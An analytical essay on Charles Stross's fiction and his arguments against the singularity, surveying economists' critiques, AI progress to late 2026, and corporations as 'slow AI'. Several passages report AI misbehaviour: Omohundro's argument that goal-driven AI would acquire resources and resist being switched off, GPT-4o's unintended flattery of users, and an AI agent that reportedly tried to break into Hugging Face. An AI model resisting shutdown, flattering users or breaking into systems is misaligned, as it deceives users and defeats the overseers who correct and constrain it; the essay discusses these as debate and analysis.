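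Krugman's problem comes from relativity. A round trip at 0.6 of the speed of light to a planet six light years away takes 20 years by the planets' clocks and 16 by the ship's. At 5% a year, a cargo that cost 100 has to bring in 265 to cover 20 years' interest, but only 218 to cover 16. The right figure is 265, because the merchant could have stayed at home and bought a bond, which would have earned 20 years' interest. Krugman's main result is that traders should calculate interest by the planets' clocks, not the ship's.

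He also proved that competition makes interest rates equal on both planets. Suppose a trader ships goods from Trantor to Earth, lends the proceeds there for *K* years, and then ships Earth goods home. If each voyage takes *N* years, the money is away for 2*N* + *K* years. Competition between shippers sets prices so that the two voyages earn exactly Trantor's interest rate, *r\**. The whole venture must also earn what a Trantor bond would:

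(1 + *r\**)²ᴺ⁺ᴷ = (1 + *r\**)²ᴺ × (1 + *r*)ᴷ

The voyages cancel out, so Earth's rate *r* must equal *r\**. This assumes that the planets are nearly at rest relative to each other. Scientific American's *Krugman's Theory of Interstellar Trade* calls that reasonable, since nearby stars move relative to one another at only 10 to 40 kilometres a second. Even at 40 kilometres a second, the planets' clocks would differ by only about a quarter of a second a year.

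Stross's starships are so slow that time dilation hardly affects them. On a thousand-year voyage at 1% of the speed of light, the crew's clocks fall only 18 days behind those at home. But his characters usually travel as data, and someone who crosses 50 light years by laser experiences no time at all. Under Krugman's rule, she still owes 50 years' interest on any loan she took out before leaving.

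Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008) raised the question of why a traveller couldn't leave a penny in the bank, fly very fast, and come home a billionaire. At 5% interest, that would take about 520 years. If this were easy, many people would do it, and their savings would push interest rates down until it stopped working. At 0.001% a year, the penny would take two and a half million years to become a billion dollars. Slow money's tiny interest rate therefore makes some economic sense in a society whose members can skip centuries.

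### What economists made of the novel

Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Age of Em*, enjoyed *Neptune's Brood* but disagreed with colleagues who found it realistic. In his Overcoming Bias post *Financing Starships*, he wrote that Krugman and Alex Tabarrok had both praised the novel's economics, and that he was criticising it because he had found nobody else doing so.

His most damaging point is that the star systems in the novel still have plenty of room for growth, so an investor who can double her money at home within decades has no reason to put it into a ship that arrives centuries later. One commenter answered that speculators buy empty land outside a city long before its centre is full, but they do so because they expect a large profit, and slow money pays almost nothing. The novel's own explanation is that a few people have become so rich that only founding a solar system or two would use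 up their fortunes. That explains how they can afford to found one better than why they would want to.

Hanson also thought that a society with so much innovation would keep waiting for better ships, but that depends on how quickly ships improve. A voyage of ten light years takes 1,000 years at 1% of the speed of light and 500 at 2%, so waiting gets travellers there sooner only if engineers can double the speed in under 500 years. Stoddard reads the setting as one where radical inventions come centuries apart, and the ships are still slow in AD 7000, which suggests that propulsion stopped improving long ago.

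Hanson also objects that the payments go in the wrong direction. He thinks people in crowded systems would pay a lot to move somewhere with room to grow, so colonies could charge immigrants instead of borrowing to attract them. The fares would repay the ship's investors in their home system, and nobody would need a special currency. This would work for a colony that was already thriving. But a new colony has a beacon, a small crew and unforeseen problems, and a good engineer might reasonably ask to be paid for going there.

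Hanson saw no reason for colonies to borrow rather than sell shares, but Stross has a good defence that he didn't use. A shareholder has to know how much profit a company makes, while a lender only needs to know whether the payment arrived. The economist Robert Townsend showed in 1979 that debt is often the better contract when checking on a borrower is expensive, and a colony a thousand years away by ship would be very hard to check on.

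Neither side says much about why a colony would pay its debts. The novel rules out force, because a warship would cost more than anything it could seize. The creditors' best threat is to stop answering, which would leave a young colony that defaulted with no supply of specialists and no notary to sign its payments. An old colony that could train its own engineers would have much less to fear, and it would also owe the most to people it had never met.

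### Heirs who kept the old rules

In *Accelerando*, the Vile Offspring and their Economics 2.0 push humans out while the humans are still alive. In *Saturn's Children*, the humans die out first, and their robot servants inherit the empty solar system and human company law without having to outbid anyone. *Stross, Charles -- Neptune's Brood*, a reader's review, calls the later metahumans "just the folks who hung around" after *Homo sapiens* went extinct. They are tougher than people but no cleverer, and they have bosses, mortgages and insurance.

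That makes their world easier to judge. Nobody can tell whether the Vile Offspring treat each other fairly, or whether fairness means anything to them. Krina's contemporaries do things that humans have done, so a reader who thinks children shouldn't be born in debt can object to Krina's debt on the same grounds. They also have some hope of reform, because people have abolished slavery and debtors' prisons, and minds built on the human pattern could presumably do the same.

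But they may be so recognisable mainly because Stross needed characters he could write about. He admitted in 2009 that fiction without human beings is "murderously difficult" to write, and that the robots of *Saturn's Children* were the nearest he had come. Strange Horizons complained that the characters of *Neptune's Brood* can copy and edit their minds like files, yet still weep, flirt and read from screens. Overcoming Bias similarly argues that copying minds ought to have changed society far more than it has. In *Accelerando*, copying minds does transform society, within a single lifetime.

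Stross gives one good reason why the old rules might last. His robots have human minds, and they took over a legal system that already favoured property owners. Those who benefited from it kept it, and the rest had no vote. The revived humans of AD 7000 are second-class citizens under the same system, which still uses their ancestors' company law.

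## Why Stross rejects the singularity

Stross ruled a singularity out of the world of *Saturn's Children*, and by June 2011 he thought one unlikely in the real world too. In a long blog post, *Three arguments against the singularity*, he complained that readers of *Accelerando* kept emailing him on the assumption that he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". The *extropians* were technology enthusiasts, many of them libertarians, who from the late 1980s discussed how to escape ageing, death and the limits of the human body. They belonged to a wider movement with the same hopes, *transhumanism*. Many were also *singularitarians*, who believe that a singularity is coming, usually soon, and often welcome it. Stross's short answer to them was "Santa Claus doesn't exist."

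### A change of mind or a misreading?

The emails were understandable, since Stross had joined an extropian mailing list in early 1991 and got many of the ideas for *Accelerando* there. He recalled this in Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion with his friend and co-author Doctorow. Journalists also treated him as an authority on the real future. Popular Science's 2004 article *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?* presented him as the "new breed of guide" that a new kind of future required. Doctorow called him "the mad antipope of the Singularity" in an essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, but added that the stories they wrote together were not futurism.

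Stross himself was more guarded in the 2003 discussion that Lebkowsky hosted. He called himself a fellow-traveller of the extropians who had no quarrel with their goals but didn't "buy the complete package". He considered *Singularity Sky* "not very" plausible and *Accelerando* a bit more rigorous, because it starts close to the present. He also thought that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was close to its limit.

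Stross did expect some of the technology. In an interview from the time of the novel's publication, which Glenn (2022) quotes in *HADRON AGE SF (42)*, he took mature nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) as "a given by the late 21st century". He saw no practical obstacle to connecting human brains directly to computers. But in another interview that year, Nekoplz's *From Dungeons to Singularity*, he said the future in "Lobsters" had seemed imminent when he wrote it, and reality had fallen shockingly far short. He was already mocking writers who used the singularity as "Magic Pixie Dust", a complaint he repeated in a 2008 interview that Canavan (2008) quotes.

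Stross doesn't predict a superintelligence in any of these remarks, so readers who took the novel as a prophecy misread it. But he also changed his mind, mainly about the people who believed in one. The best evidence is a later part of the 2012 discussion, Lebkowsky and Stross's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), where he said that his attitude had "evolved over time" and that anyone could follow the change by reading *Accelerando* and then *The Rapture of the Nerds*, the comic novel he wrote with Doctorow between 2003 and 2011. In the second book, the two writers took ideas that Stross had treated "rather less critically" in the first and pushed them until they failed.

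In the same discussion he described *Accelerando* as "a non-cynical look at a singularity". In 2026 cstross told Hacker News readers never to let anyone call it techno-optimistic or pro-AI. The two descriptions are compatible because the novel takes the singularity seriously as an event and depicts it as a catastrophe for people.

### Why build a machine with moods?

Stross admits in the 2011 essay that he can't prove a singularity won't happen. He argues only that the odds are poor. His case against superhuman AI has four premises:

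1. The route to superhuman AI that Vinge described passes through AI at the human level.
2. Human intelligence grew out of human bodies, and evolution kept it because it helped people survive. A machine has little use for that inheritance.
3. People who pay for a machine want work from it, so they will leave out laziness, emotional instability and "motivations of its own".
4. A conscious program might have rights. If switching one off could be murder, societies may restrict the research, as they restrict destructive research on human embryos.

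If all four claims are right, hardly anyone will build AI that works like a human mind, and superhuman AI will not develop from such systems. Stross doesn't want a self-driving car that argues with him about the destination, or an abandoned software project that sues him for financial support.

Stross also describes what engineers might build instead, using an idea from the novelist Karl Schroeder that appears in Stross's novel *Rule 34* (2011). Some people with brain damage locate their sense of self in an object outside their bodies. An AI's sense of self could likewise be fixed on its user, so that it would treat the user's needs as its own. Stross thinks such a machine would be no more likely to make itself cleverer than "your right hand is likely to grow a motorcycle".

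Michael Anissimov, a singularitarian blogger, attacked the first premise by asking whether engineers had needed to copy a bird to produce flight, or a fish to produce a submarine. Stross also liked to compare AI with flight. In an email interview at about the time of the essay, he said that asking when AI would improve itself was like asking in 1901 when a flapping aircraft would lay eggs. In 2012 he remarked that real AI might resemble human intelligence as little as a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull. Stross concluded that machines will not become like people, while Anissimov concluded that they can overtake people without doing so. Anissimov's argument is stronger, because a 737 flies much faster than a seagull and engineers did not have to build an artificial seagull before they could make one.

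Other critics objected to the motorcycle example. A program that searches for the best way to reach a goal need not have emotions or care about itself. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives such a program reasons to improve itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Suppose an AI of Schroeder's kind cares only about its user's health. It could find better treatments with more computing power, and it couldn't protect the user if somebody turned it off. Unlike a hand, a machine able to plan a person's medical care could reason this way.

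The third premise depends on what people want, and several readers told Stross that somebody would build a self-directed AI just because it sounded exciting. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, first posted on Stross's blog, Naam agreed with Stross that there was little incentive to build strong AI and that very little work on it was under way. This has turned out badly wrong. DeepMind had already started in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, and OpenAI followed in 2015.

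The premise also assumes that designers choose a machine's traits one by one. Developers train today's models on huge amounts of human writing and then reward the behaviour they like, which can produce traits they did not intend. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model flatter users excessively. The company had caused this unintentionally by giving too much weight to users' immediate approval.

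The ethical obstacle in the fourth premise has had little effect. Legislators have mostly written AI laws to protect people from machines, and Idaho and Utah have ruled out AI personhood.

Robin Hanson made a more general complaint in *Stross on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, calling the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He thought most thoughtful singularitarians would accept that programmers would make hand-coded AI helpful and free of human failings. The dispute was over when AI would arrive, how fast it would improve, whether the growth would happen in one place, and how it would affect the economy, and Stross had said almost nothing about these questions. Hanson did not believe in a sudden explosion either. Stross's essay links to Hanson's *The Betterness Explosion*, published shortly before, which argues that "intelligence" is a name for many separate abilities, so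 one machine is unlikely to find a trick that improves them all at once.

### A holy war over uploading

Stross thinks uploading is possible in principle unless mind and body are separate substances. He expects the resistance to come from religious believers, because if a scan of a brain's wiring captures the whole person, then people have no immortal souls, and believers would have to accept that their dead relatives are not in heaven. He predicts a "holy war to end holy wars" before uploading becomes common.

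Stross's critics thought religions were more adaptable than he assumed. A church could teach that the upload is a soulless copy, or that the soul has moved into the computer. Many believers accept modern medicine and still make pilgrimages to Lourdes. Uploading could also develop first in a country where few people share the Christian idea of the soul. These are good objections to the claim that religion would stop uploading, but not to the milder claim that people would quarrel bitterly about it. Nobody has uploaded a person, so neither side has any evidence yet.

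Second, Stross argues that people would make poor software. He quotes Moravec's 1993 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, which compares a human mind in a world of programs to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins. Such a mind would need a simulated body and surroundings, which take computing time, and it would face economic pressure to remove them. Stross suspects that the body will be harder to upload than the mind, because humans evolved to need contact with the living world.

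But Moravec was describing a universe that has already become a computer network full of faster minds. If he is right, the singularity happens and humans do badly in it, which is the plot of *Accelerando*. Hanson similarly argued that uploads might arrive before powerful AI and dominate the economy for some time, even if they are uncompetitive in the long run.

### Simulated ancestors

The third argument concerns Nick Bostrom's 2003 *simulation argument*. Bostrom reasoned that at least one of three things is probably true: almost no civilisation survives long enough to be able to simulate its ancestors in detail, almost none that can do so wants to, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. Stross objects that nobody inside a simulation could test the idea. He also suspects that anyone advanced enough to run one would have no interest in ancestors as primitive as twenty-first-century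 humans.

Hanson replied that a lack of interest isn't enough, because a tiny fraction of an enormous population can still be large. About 100 billion people have lived so far. Suppose they have a billion billion descendants, and only one in a trillion ever runs a simulation of all human history. That makes a million simulations of 100 billion people each, so simulated people outnumber the originals by a million to one. Stross's argument works only if the number of simulations is close to zero.

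Stross is more convincing when he says the simulation argument can't be tested, but that has little bearing on the singularity, since people could be living in a simulation whose operators keep AI from advancing beyond chess programs. Several readers wondered why he had included the argument. He seems to have done so because it often appears alongside the other two ideas and because it offers an afterlife without a god.

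### The religion argument

This suspicion about what believers were really after became Stross's main theme. He was already comparing the singularity to religion three years before the essay, in a blog entry from the summer of 2008 called "That old-time new-time religion", which Soft Machines (2009) recommended to readers who wanted to know his views. In 2012 he said he had slowly and uneasily realised that singularitarian belief had the same structure as millenarian Christianity, which expects the present world to end soon and a perfect age to follow. In both, a being of unlimited power arrives, ordinary history stops, and the faithful live for ever.

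In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross (2017) called transhumanism "a warmed-over Christian heresy". He traced it to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted science to bring every dead person back to life. Stross also discussed *Roko's Basilisk*, a 2010 LessWrong thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. He compared the idea to some of the nastiest ideas in Presbyterian Protestantism.

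Readers in the thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross* called Stross's argument guilt by association when he first wrote about Fedorov, in a follow-up to the 2011 essay. One asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. Another observed that owing a good deal to Martin Luther, who was viciously antisemitic, doesn't make the Enlightenment antisemitic. Fedorov's errors matter only if modern transhumanists have inherited them. Stross's history is also incomplete, since Vinge took the idea of an intelligence explosion from I. J. Good, who was thinking about computers.

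A better version of the argument leaves Fedorov out. People have always wanted to hear that they won't die, so they are likely to be careless in checking a theory that promises it. In the Leipzig talk, Stross told his listeners to look for places in the story where the phrase "and then a miracle happens" would fit. This is good advice, and it applies to Moravec's brain surgery, which assumes a complete understanding of the brain. But following it means examining each step on its merits, and a step that passes is sound even if the person who proposed it wanted to live forever.

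Stross was still making much the same criticism twenty years after *Accelerando* came out, when he spoke to AFP about TESCREAL, a label that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the historian Émile Torres gave to a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism and singularitarianism. He sees it as what happens when bright, technically minded former Christians "reinvent religion". He was working on a story in which humanity's distant descendants fight holy wars over who will set the rules in an uploaded heaven that nobody has built. In 2011 he had expected the war to be between the churches and the uploaders.

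### Language models

Stross has been as dismissive of chatbots as of the singularity. In *THOUGHT FOR THE DAY*, an undated post under the name cstross, he announced that the singularity "has been cancelled" and that the world was getting a "spamularity" instead, made of spam generators built to convince gullible people that they are intelligent. Boucher quotes another post in which Stross refuses to open a ChatGPT account for two reasons unrelated to its intelligence: he expects hackers to steal the user database, and he considers being seen to use it "potential career poison" for a novelist.

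His most recent statement is *On the non-use of AI in my writing process*, which oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026) lists under 1 August and quotes at some length. He sees "no reason to credit LLMs with sentience" and describes large language models as word-association mechanisms that have no bodies and cannot connect the numbers standing for words with anything in the world. People sense a mind behind the text because they evolved to look for intentions everywhere. A human who found lion droppings and assumed a lion was nearby lived longer than one who didn't. Joseph Weizenbaum noticed the same habit in the 1960s in people who used ELIZA, his very simple chatbot.

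The point about human psychology is sound, so a chatbot's fluent account of its feelings is poor evidence that it has any. The claim about words and the world is weaker than it was. Many models now take in images as well as text, and some can control a body. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at tasks with a simulated humanoid. It could hardly have done so without connecting words to objects and movements, even if the objects were simulated. That wouldn't make it sentient, and Stross may well be right that it is not.

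### The forecasts in December 2026

The 2011 essay ends by predicting no hard take-off (a jump to superintelligence within days or months), no slow one, and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst" of any kind. Instead, it predicts that people will live among "increasingly solicitous machines" with the intelligence of "the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) highlighted this prediction.

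More than a billion people consult chatbots about their work, health and love lives, and the word "solicitous" fits those chatbots very well. But AI has also turned out to be better than people at some of the hardest intellectual work. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is intractably hard in general. A month later the start-up Physical Superintelligence gave an AI research system a famous question about quantum computers, and the system found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Software, which plausible prose can't fool, has checked both proofs line by line. "Spam generator"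 is therefore no longer a reasonable description of what these models can do.

These results refute the essay's first premise, since the systems surpassed most mathematicians without first becoming like people. Stross came closer in 2017, when he predicted "self-optimizing tools that defy human comprehension". In the same passage he wrote that nobody wanted human-like, self-directed AI except "some freaks in university cognitive science departments". Companies now sell agents that accept a goal, plan the steps and carry them out. These agents have much more freedom than a hand, though they are not fully self-directed because customers choose the goal.

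Stross thought machines that serve people would bring disaster only if people had self-destructive impulses. The August links page also quotes a commentary on an AI agent that tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The commentary denies that any mind or malice was involved and describes millions of blind attempts, one of which "got somewhere". If that is accurate, Stross is right that the agent was not a person, but a program can still do damage in pursuit of a goal, as his critics say.

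It is harder to say whether a take-off has begun. The evaluator METR judged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

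Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Both findings could be true, because if writing code takes 40% of a project's time and AI cuts that to zero, the remaining 60% means the project goes only about 1.7 times as fast. DeepMind's position has since shifted. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

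A doubled pace can lead to very different futures. Suppose one doubling of ability takes twelve months. If each doubling then halves the time needed for the next, they take six months, three months and so on, and the endless series fits into two years, which is Vinge's singularity. If AI's help doubles the pace only once, every later doubling takes six months. METR's figure is consistent with either. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity", but the evidence doesn't yet support him, and he has a commercial interest in the claim. Stross can still say that no hard take-off has happened, but his denial of even a slow one looks wrong if METR's estimate is correct.

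In a 2011 email interview, Stross was asked what milestone would convince him that human-level AI was less than five years away. He named a good simulation of a neuron together with a working model of how the brain operates. He also said he would "start stocking up on canned goods and ammunition" when a household robot could clean a toilet or put a new hem on a pair of jeans.

Readers who discussed this answer worked out why the toilet is difficult. It may not be white or made of porcelain, so a robot can't find dirt just by looking for the wrong colour. There may be a rug on the lid and a pile of magazines on the tank, which the robot has to move and then put back. Plastic caps cover the bolts and come off if it scrubs too hard. The start-up Somatic supplies robots that clean toilets in commercial washrooms, but a washroom the robot has a map of is much easier than a stranger's bathroom.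 Jeans are hard because cloth changes shape whenever anything touches it. In November Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid had picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz with 96% success. That is impressive, but car parts are stiff and a production line is orderly, so on this evidence Stross doesn't need to worry yet.

However, the test has aged badly as a warning, because anyone who waited for a machine that could clean a toilet would have missed most of what has happened so far. Machines have learned to prove theorems before learning to do housework. This fits Moravec's observation in *Mind Children* that it is easier to make a computer do well on an adult's intelligence test than to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old.

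The essay's practical advice doesn't depend on any of this. Stross concluded that it was unwise to live as if superintelligence or uploading would arrive in his lifetime. In a comment quoted by a reader of Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he wasn't convinced the singularity *wouldn't* happen, but was "deathly tired" of fans who wanted to know exactly how soon they could leave their bodies behind. He suggested that they take better care of those bodies in the meantime to improve their chances of living to see it.

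## Corporations as slow artificial intelligence

Stross doubts that superhuman machines are coming, but he has argued since 2010 that people already live among an older kind of artificial mind, the corporation. He later called corporations *slow AI*, meaning artificial goal-seeking agents built from people and rules.

### "Invaders from Mars"

Stross first set out the idea in "Invaders from Mars", a blog post of December 2010 about why voters feel powerless. In the post, which the blog ayjay quotes at length, he called corporations "hive organisms". Workers join and leave, but while they belong they put the company's goals before their own. The company pursues growth and profit and avoids pain in the form of lawsuits, prosecution or a falling share price. It lasts about thirty years on average but could live for ever. Companies also reach huge audiences through the media and can outspend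 most critics in court. Stross concluded that the world's political order now served "non-human entities with non-human goals", and he compared this to a successful alien invasion.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi had published a similar idea less than two weeks earlier. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (Shalizi, 2010) argued that the singularity had already happened, that people call it the industrial revolution, and that it produced markets and bureaucracies, vast information-processing systems that keep expanding and treat people as disposable. Stross probably knew the post, because he commented on a full reprint of it in *Awaiting the owl* (Nielsen Hayden, 2010) a few days before publishing his own. But his comments were about fallen monarchies and human-level AI, and he didn't mention companies.

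Two economists answered Stross within days. Boudreaux (2010), in *Open Letter to Charlie Stross*, thought the description fitted governments much better, because they grow, look no further than the next election and have killed tens of millions of their own people, and because citizens can't switch to a competitor. The point about governments is fair, but it extends Stross's argument more than it refutes it. Not everybody can walk away from a company either. A taxi driver undercut by Uber was never its customer, and Stross later pointed out that Facebook holds information about people who have never joined.

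Paul Krugman's objection, quoted on the science fiction site Futurismic, is harder to answer. He saw no "immortal hive-minds" in the financial crash of 2008, only greedy individuals who used companies to enrich themselves and often wrecked them. *Looting* (1993), by George Akerlof and Paul Romer, had described how owners profit by bankrupting a firm if they can pay themselves more than it is worth and leave the debts to somebody else. A company run this way isn't pursuing growth or avoiding pain.

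### The paperclip maximizer

By the time of his Leipzig talk in December 2017, Stross was comparing companies to the *paperclip maximizer*, a hypothetical AI that Nick Bostrom described in 2003. Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It could harm people without any hostility toward them, because they are made of atoms that it could use for paperclips and they might switch it off. Making it more intelligent wouldn't make it safer, because it would use the extra intelligence to make paperclips.

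The example depends on *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps. As Steve Omohundro pointed out, almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and stay switched on. So a designer can't make a powerful machine safe merely by choosing a harmless-sounding goal.

Elon Musk was warning about such machines in 2017, and Stross told his audience that Musk already owned three. His reasoning was:

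1. Corporations are artificial, but the law treats them as people. An English legal treatise of the 1790s already described them as bodies with "perpetual succession under an artificial form" that could own property and sue. From 1844 anyone in Britain could register one for a fee.
2. They have goals that don't depend on any particular member. A company can replace each worker, as a body replaces its cells, and it can dismiss even a chief executive who damages it.
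3. Whatever a company is supposedly for, it must make money, or it will go bust or a bigger company will swallow it. Stross called this instrumental convergence.
4. When the law gets in the way of making money, companies try to change the law.

Charles Stross describes corporations as slow artificial intelligences, and dates the invention of AI to somewhere between 1553, when English merchants were setting up one of the first joint-stock companies, and Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844. If he is right, society already contains powerful artificial agents that pursue their goals at people's expense, and it has had a few centuries' practice at restraining them.

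The third premise is true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Stross needs. He said that making money is as vital to a company as breathing is to a mammal, but mammals breathe only as much as they need to. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition removes firms that lose money and keeps those that make some, whether or not anyone in them is trying to maximise profit. A family brewery that covers its costs can carry on for generations without maximising its profit. The pressure to maximise is much greater on a company with close rivals, or one whose shareholders would sell to a more ruthless owner.

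The mechanism also differs from Bostrom's. His paperclip machine reasons that it needs resources, and could do so on its first day. Markets favor firms that pursue money without anyone having to reason this way, because firms that neglect it disappear. That takes years, and many firms can do odd things in the meantime.

Musk's companies are poor examples for Stross's argument. Stross called Tesla a battery maximizer, SpaceX a maximizer of cargo in orbit and SolarCity a maximizer of solar panels, all built to reward shareholders "even if by doing so they cook the planet". But Tesla and SolarCity sold products that reduce carbon emissions, and SpaceX exists because Musk wants people to live on Mars, a goal no investor seeking the best return would have chosen. These companies support Krugman's view that a determined owner can make a corporation serve his own purposes.

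Stross acknowledged that real companies, unlike the imaginary paperclip maximizer, have several goals at once, including whatever their current boss wants. Later retellings tend to omit this qualification. *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (Mishra, 2025), for example, describes companies as pursuing the single objective of profit with "ruthless, blind efficiency".

### Cars, captured regulators and late laws

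Stross's better example is the car industry, in which many companies do the maximizing together. Cars need petrol stations and pipelines, and those need oil from somebody's land. Stross connected this need to the occupation of Iraq and Western support for the Saudi monarchy. Cars also bring laws against jaywalking and suburbs too spread out for buses, so more people need cars. Car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers all gained from each step, though no single firm planned this.

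Stross put road deaths at about one and a quarter million a year and said that the toll rivalled that of the First World War. Soldiers died at almost twice that rate during the war, but it ended after four years.

Government regulation has made cars much safer. Seat belts were not standard in the 1950s, and American road deaths per mile have fallen by more than three-quarters since Congress began setting safety standards in 1966, though better roads and hospitals also helped. Stross called regulation the main tool for stopping paperclip maximizers from running amok, and described two ways it fails.

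*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. Most people who understand a complicated business come from inside it, so governments recruit them and they look after their former colleagues. Stross's example was Ajit Pai, once a lawyer for the telephone company Verizon, who ran the American communications regulator when it voted to scrap net neutrality, the rule against internet providers favouring some traffic over the rest. An official can also have a direct financial stake. Ernest Marples, Britain's transport minister in the 1960s when the government closed many branch railways and built motorways, made a fortune from shares in a motorway builder.

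*Regulatory lag* happens when a technology has changed by the time a law governing it takes effect. European websites had to start warning visitors about tracking cookies in 2011, by which time they had other ways to track people. Stross thought the rule would have been useful in 1993. Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, had estimated that it went through five years' worth of change each calendar year, so by that measure the rule was about ninety years late. Europe's highest court did not rule that Uber was a transport business until 2017, eight years after its founding, and taxi drivers had to earn a living in the meantime.

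The talk's political conclusion is much weaker. Stross said that large companies had captured democratic institutions, and that the votes for Brexit and Donald Trump were largely protests against this. But most big British companies that took a side wanted to stay in the European Union, and they lost. If they had captured the state as thoroughly as he suggested, voters could hardly have overruled them on such an important economic question.

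### Chiang's missing insight

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang published the same comparison ten days before the talk, and Stross said he came across it halfway through writing his own. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) begins with Musk's variation on the paperclip story, in which an AI that picks strawberries ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang found it strange that a machine could be clever enough to do this without ever considering whether it was a good idea, then realised that corporations also lack this kind of reflection.

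Chiang called the ability that companies lack *insight*, which in psychology means recognising one's own condition. The people who run a company have it, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. Chiang wanted companies to "wake up" and behave better, whereas Stross put his hopes in regulation and admitted he had no solution to its failures.

Chiang and Stross also disagree about machines. Chiang thought technology billionaires expected a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves. He considered their fears sincere but not evidence of a real threat. Boing Boing (2017) attributed this theory to Stross too, but Stross complained only that Musk couldn't see the resemblance between companies and AI. He thought software would be harder to control than companies because it changes too fast for the law.

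Because of this difference, Scott Alexander's reply to Chiang, in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), works only against Chiang. Alexander accepted that companies and superintelligences would both be *optimizers*, systems that push relentlessly towards a goal. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy offline friendships, in the sense that the people who make it up know this, but it has no incentive to act on the knowledge. A superintelligence might likewise understand human values without acting on them. Alexander objected to using the likeness as proof that superintelligence will never exist. Fusion power plants resemble stars, but the existence of stars doesn't show that fusion power is impossible.

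Some of Chiang's readers answered that he was writing about capitalism and didn't need to settle the question of AI. That is a reasonable defence of most of the essay, but not of the passage where he dismisses the threat from AI. If anything, the comparison with corporations is a reason to worry more. People have struggled to control corporations, which are slow artificial agents that can't do anything without human help, and faster agents that don't need that help would presumably be harder to control.

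### Monsters without minds

The political scientist Henry Farrell and Shalizi rejected the idea that such systems want anything. An internet joke shows a language model as a *shoggoth*, one of the shapeless slaves that rebel against their creators in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) replied that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, and *On Shoggothim* (Shalizi, 2023) listed them: the market, the corporation, the state and even the democratic state.

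These systems all compress information. A battery maker doesn't need to know how lithium is mined, because the price sums up what matters. A tax form reduces a household to a few numbers, and an election reduces millions of opinions to one result. Language models do something similar to the written record. In *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the argument, Farrell (2023) wrote that modern life is impossible without such systems, and that they look monstrous to anyone harmed by one. But none of them is intelligent or can make choices on its own behalf.

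Farrell and Shalizi developed this argument with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They suggested that people turn markets and states into characters because stories need characters, and that chatbots invite the same mistake. They allowed that more agent-like AI might come later. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi were still "unimpressed by stories about paperclip maximizers".

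Their account leads to different remedies. A price has no values to improve, but people can change which costs it includes, as a carbon tax does. Farrell and colleagues pointed to libel law, deposit insurance and financial regulators, which exist because people campaigned for them for years.

Brad DeLong's *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) has since joined the two vocabularies by applying the term "slow-AIs" to systems of this kind. One of his examples is the American army in Vietnam, which measured progress by counting enemy dead. An army is not a company and does not seek profit, so the example supports Boudreaux's point that governments belong in the comparison.

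Farrell and Shalizi are right about markets, which have no head office and no plan, but a company has a board that adopts plans and can be held to them. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that such a group can reach conclusions of its own. Suppose a company will build a factory only if demand is high enough and the process is safe. If one of its three directors doubts only the demand and another doubts only the safety, a majority still accepts each condition. A board that votes on the conditions separately will then approve a factory that two of its three directors would reject.

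| | Is demand high enough? | Is the process safe? | Would build |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the directors thinks demand is high enough and a majority thinks the process is safe, so a company that follows its own rule will build the factory, even though two of the three directors think it shouldn't and none of them is greedy or stupid. The example supports Stross's second premise, because the company's decision comes from its rules as well as its members' wishes. It doesn't show that the company has a mind, and two alarmed directors could still change the rule.

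### How a company differs from a superintelligence

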